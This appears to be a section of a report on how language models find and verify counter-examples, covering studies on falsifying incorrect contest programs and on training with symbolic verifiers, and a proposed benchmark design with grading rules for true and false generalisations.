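### Counter-examples that a program can test

A program can test some counter-examples without a source. For example, a few lines of code can check the last letter of all 32 NFL team names. The same approach works for much harder claims in mathematics and programming.

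*Can Language Models Falsify?* automatically checks language models' counter-examples to 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A counter-example here is an input that the contest rules allow but that makes the program give the wrong output. A script checks that the input follows the rules, and the system then runs the incorrect program and a correct one on it. If the input is valid and the outputs differ, the counter-example is genuine.

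The models, from late 2024 and early 2025, rarely succeeded. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counter-examples for fewer than 9% of the programs under the main test conditions, although its contest rating implied it could solve nearly half of the problems itself.

In a further test, each model produced random inputs and wrote its own simple solution, then searched for an input on which that solution disagreed with the incorrect program. On average, 35% of attempts ended with a false counter-example, and errors in the model's own solution caused 86% of these. Running code therefore helps only if the code that decides the answer is correct. DeepSeek V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% when it was given the correct solution to compare against.

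More recent work uses this kind of test to train models as well. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) starts with true theorems from university mathematics and removes one condition from each. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without the word "prime", and 4 is a counter-example. The paper keeps 4,707 false statements, each with a program that checks whether a proposed counter-example meets the remaining conditions and breaks the conclusion. A person reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and found 173 of them correct.

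The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate correct counter-examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the program's verdict. They tried an outcome-only reward scheme, which gave credit only for breaking the conclusion, and a partial-credit scheme, which also gave some credit for meeting the conditions and for using the right format. They tested each version of the model on false statements and on 347 true theorems.

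| Version of the model | Valid counter-examples to false statements | True theorems recognised, in the training format | True theorems recognised, when asked "true or false?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| After imitation | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| After partial-credit rewards | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| After outcome-only rewards | 50% | 65% | 84% |

After imitation training, the model no longer recognised any true theorem presented in the training format and instead confidently invented counter-examples. All of its training statements had been false, so it had learned to produce something that looked like a counter-example to any statement. This happened in all four training runs and in a second model, Gemma 3 4B. It is the most direct evidence that training can make a model invent exceptions to true generalisations, although it comes from mathematics and small models.

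The two reward schemes performed equally well on false statements but very differently on true ones. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit. It may also come partly from a penalty that only the partial-credit scheme had, which deducted 0.3 points when the model answered that there was no counter-example.

Formal proof is a stricter check, but it may not test the example the model named. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, had models propose a counter-example and then prove that one exists in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. They warn that a valid proof of existence need not use the proposed example, so a model could name the wrong object and still prove the statement false with a different one. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it correctly said that an NFL game had ended 32–19 but named a game that had not. A checker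 therefore has to test the named example itself.

By 2026, models could find checkable counter-examples to conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle. In July, Claude Fable 5 found one to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for more than 80 years. The conjecture implies that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two points to the same place. The counter-example is a formula that sends three points to the same place, which anyone can confirm with ordinary arithmetic. Confirming that the formula is the right kind of map requires a longer calculation, which computer algebra software can do.

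Models were less reliable at judging the same formula. In an informal test of 14 models without web search, seven confirmed the formula, but five wrongly rejected it, claiming that it failed one of the conjecture's conditions. Running the calculation is a more reliable way to check a claim like this than asking a model for a verdict.

### A test set with true and false generalisations

As the results on true theorems show, a test needs both true and false generalisations. *HALoGEN*'s senator questions cover only the true kind, while a test with only false ones would reward a model that always names somebody. A developer could build a test set with equal numbers of both as follows:

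1. Choose classes with complete public records, such as a state's senators, the winners of a prize or the teams in a league. Include both small and large classes.
2. Write the generalisations in pairs that look alike. "No New Hampshire senator attended the University of Pennsylvania" is true, while "No New Hampshire senator attended Bowdoin College" is false. Include some false generalisations with only one, little-known exception.
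3. Put each generalisation to the model as a neutral question, as a request for an exception and as a user's assertion, to measure the effect of the wording.
4. Repeat each question in new conversations and with different wording, to find out which false exceptions recur.
5. Ask separately about each person the model names and each true exception it misses. The answers help to distinguish a missing fact from a failed search.

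The grader would score each reply according to whether an exception exists:

| Reply | No exception exists | At least one exception exists |
|---|---|---|
| Names a true exception | Not possible | Right |
| Names a false exception | Wrong | Wrong |
| "There is none" | Right | Wrong |
| "I do not know" | Abstention | Abstention |

If a reply names several people, the grader should check each one, so that a true exception does not hide a false one. If a name is missing from the record, a human reviewer should check the whole claim and not just the name, because the record may be incomplete.

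A single accuracy figure would not distinguish inventing exceptions from denying real ones, so the developer should report how often the model names a false exception when none exists, how often it names a false one when a true one exists, and how often it wrongly denies that there is one. If the model named false exceptions to 5% of 500 true generalisations, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3% to 7%. Even a model that named none in 500 attempts could have a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

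A developer could also use the same replies to test the detection methods. The developer would run each method on the exceptions that the models proposed and record how many false ones and how many true ones it removed. The developer should report the results separately for false exceptions that a model gave once and those it gave every time, to show whether the method catches recurring errors.
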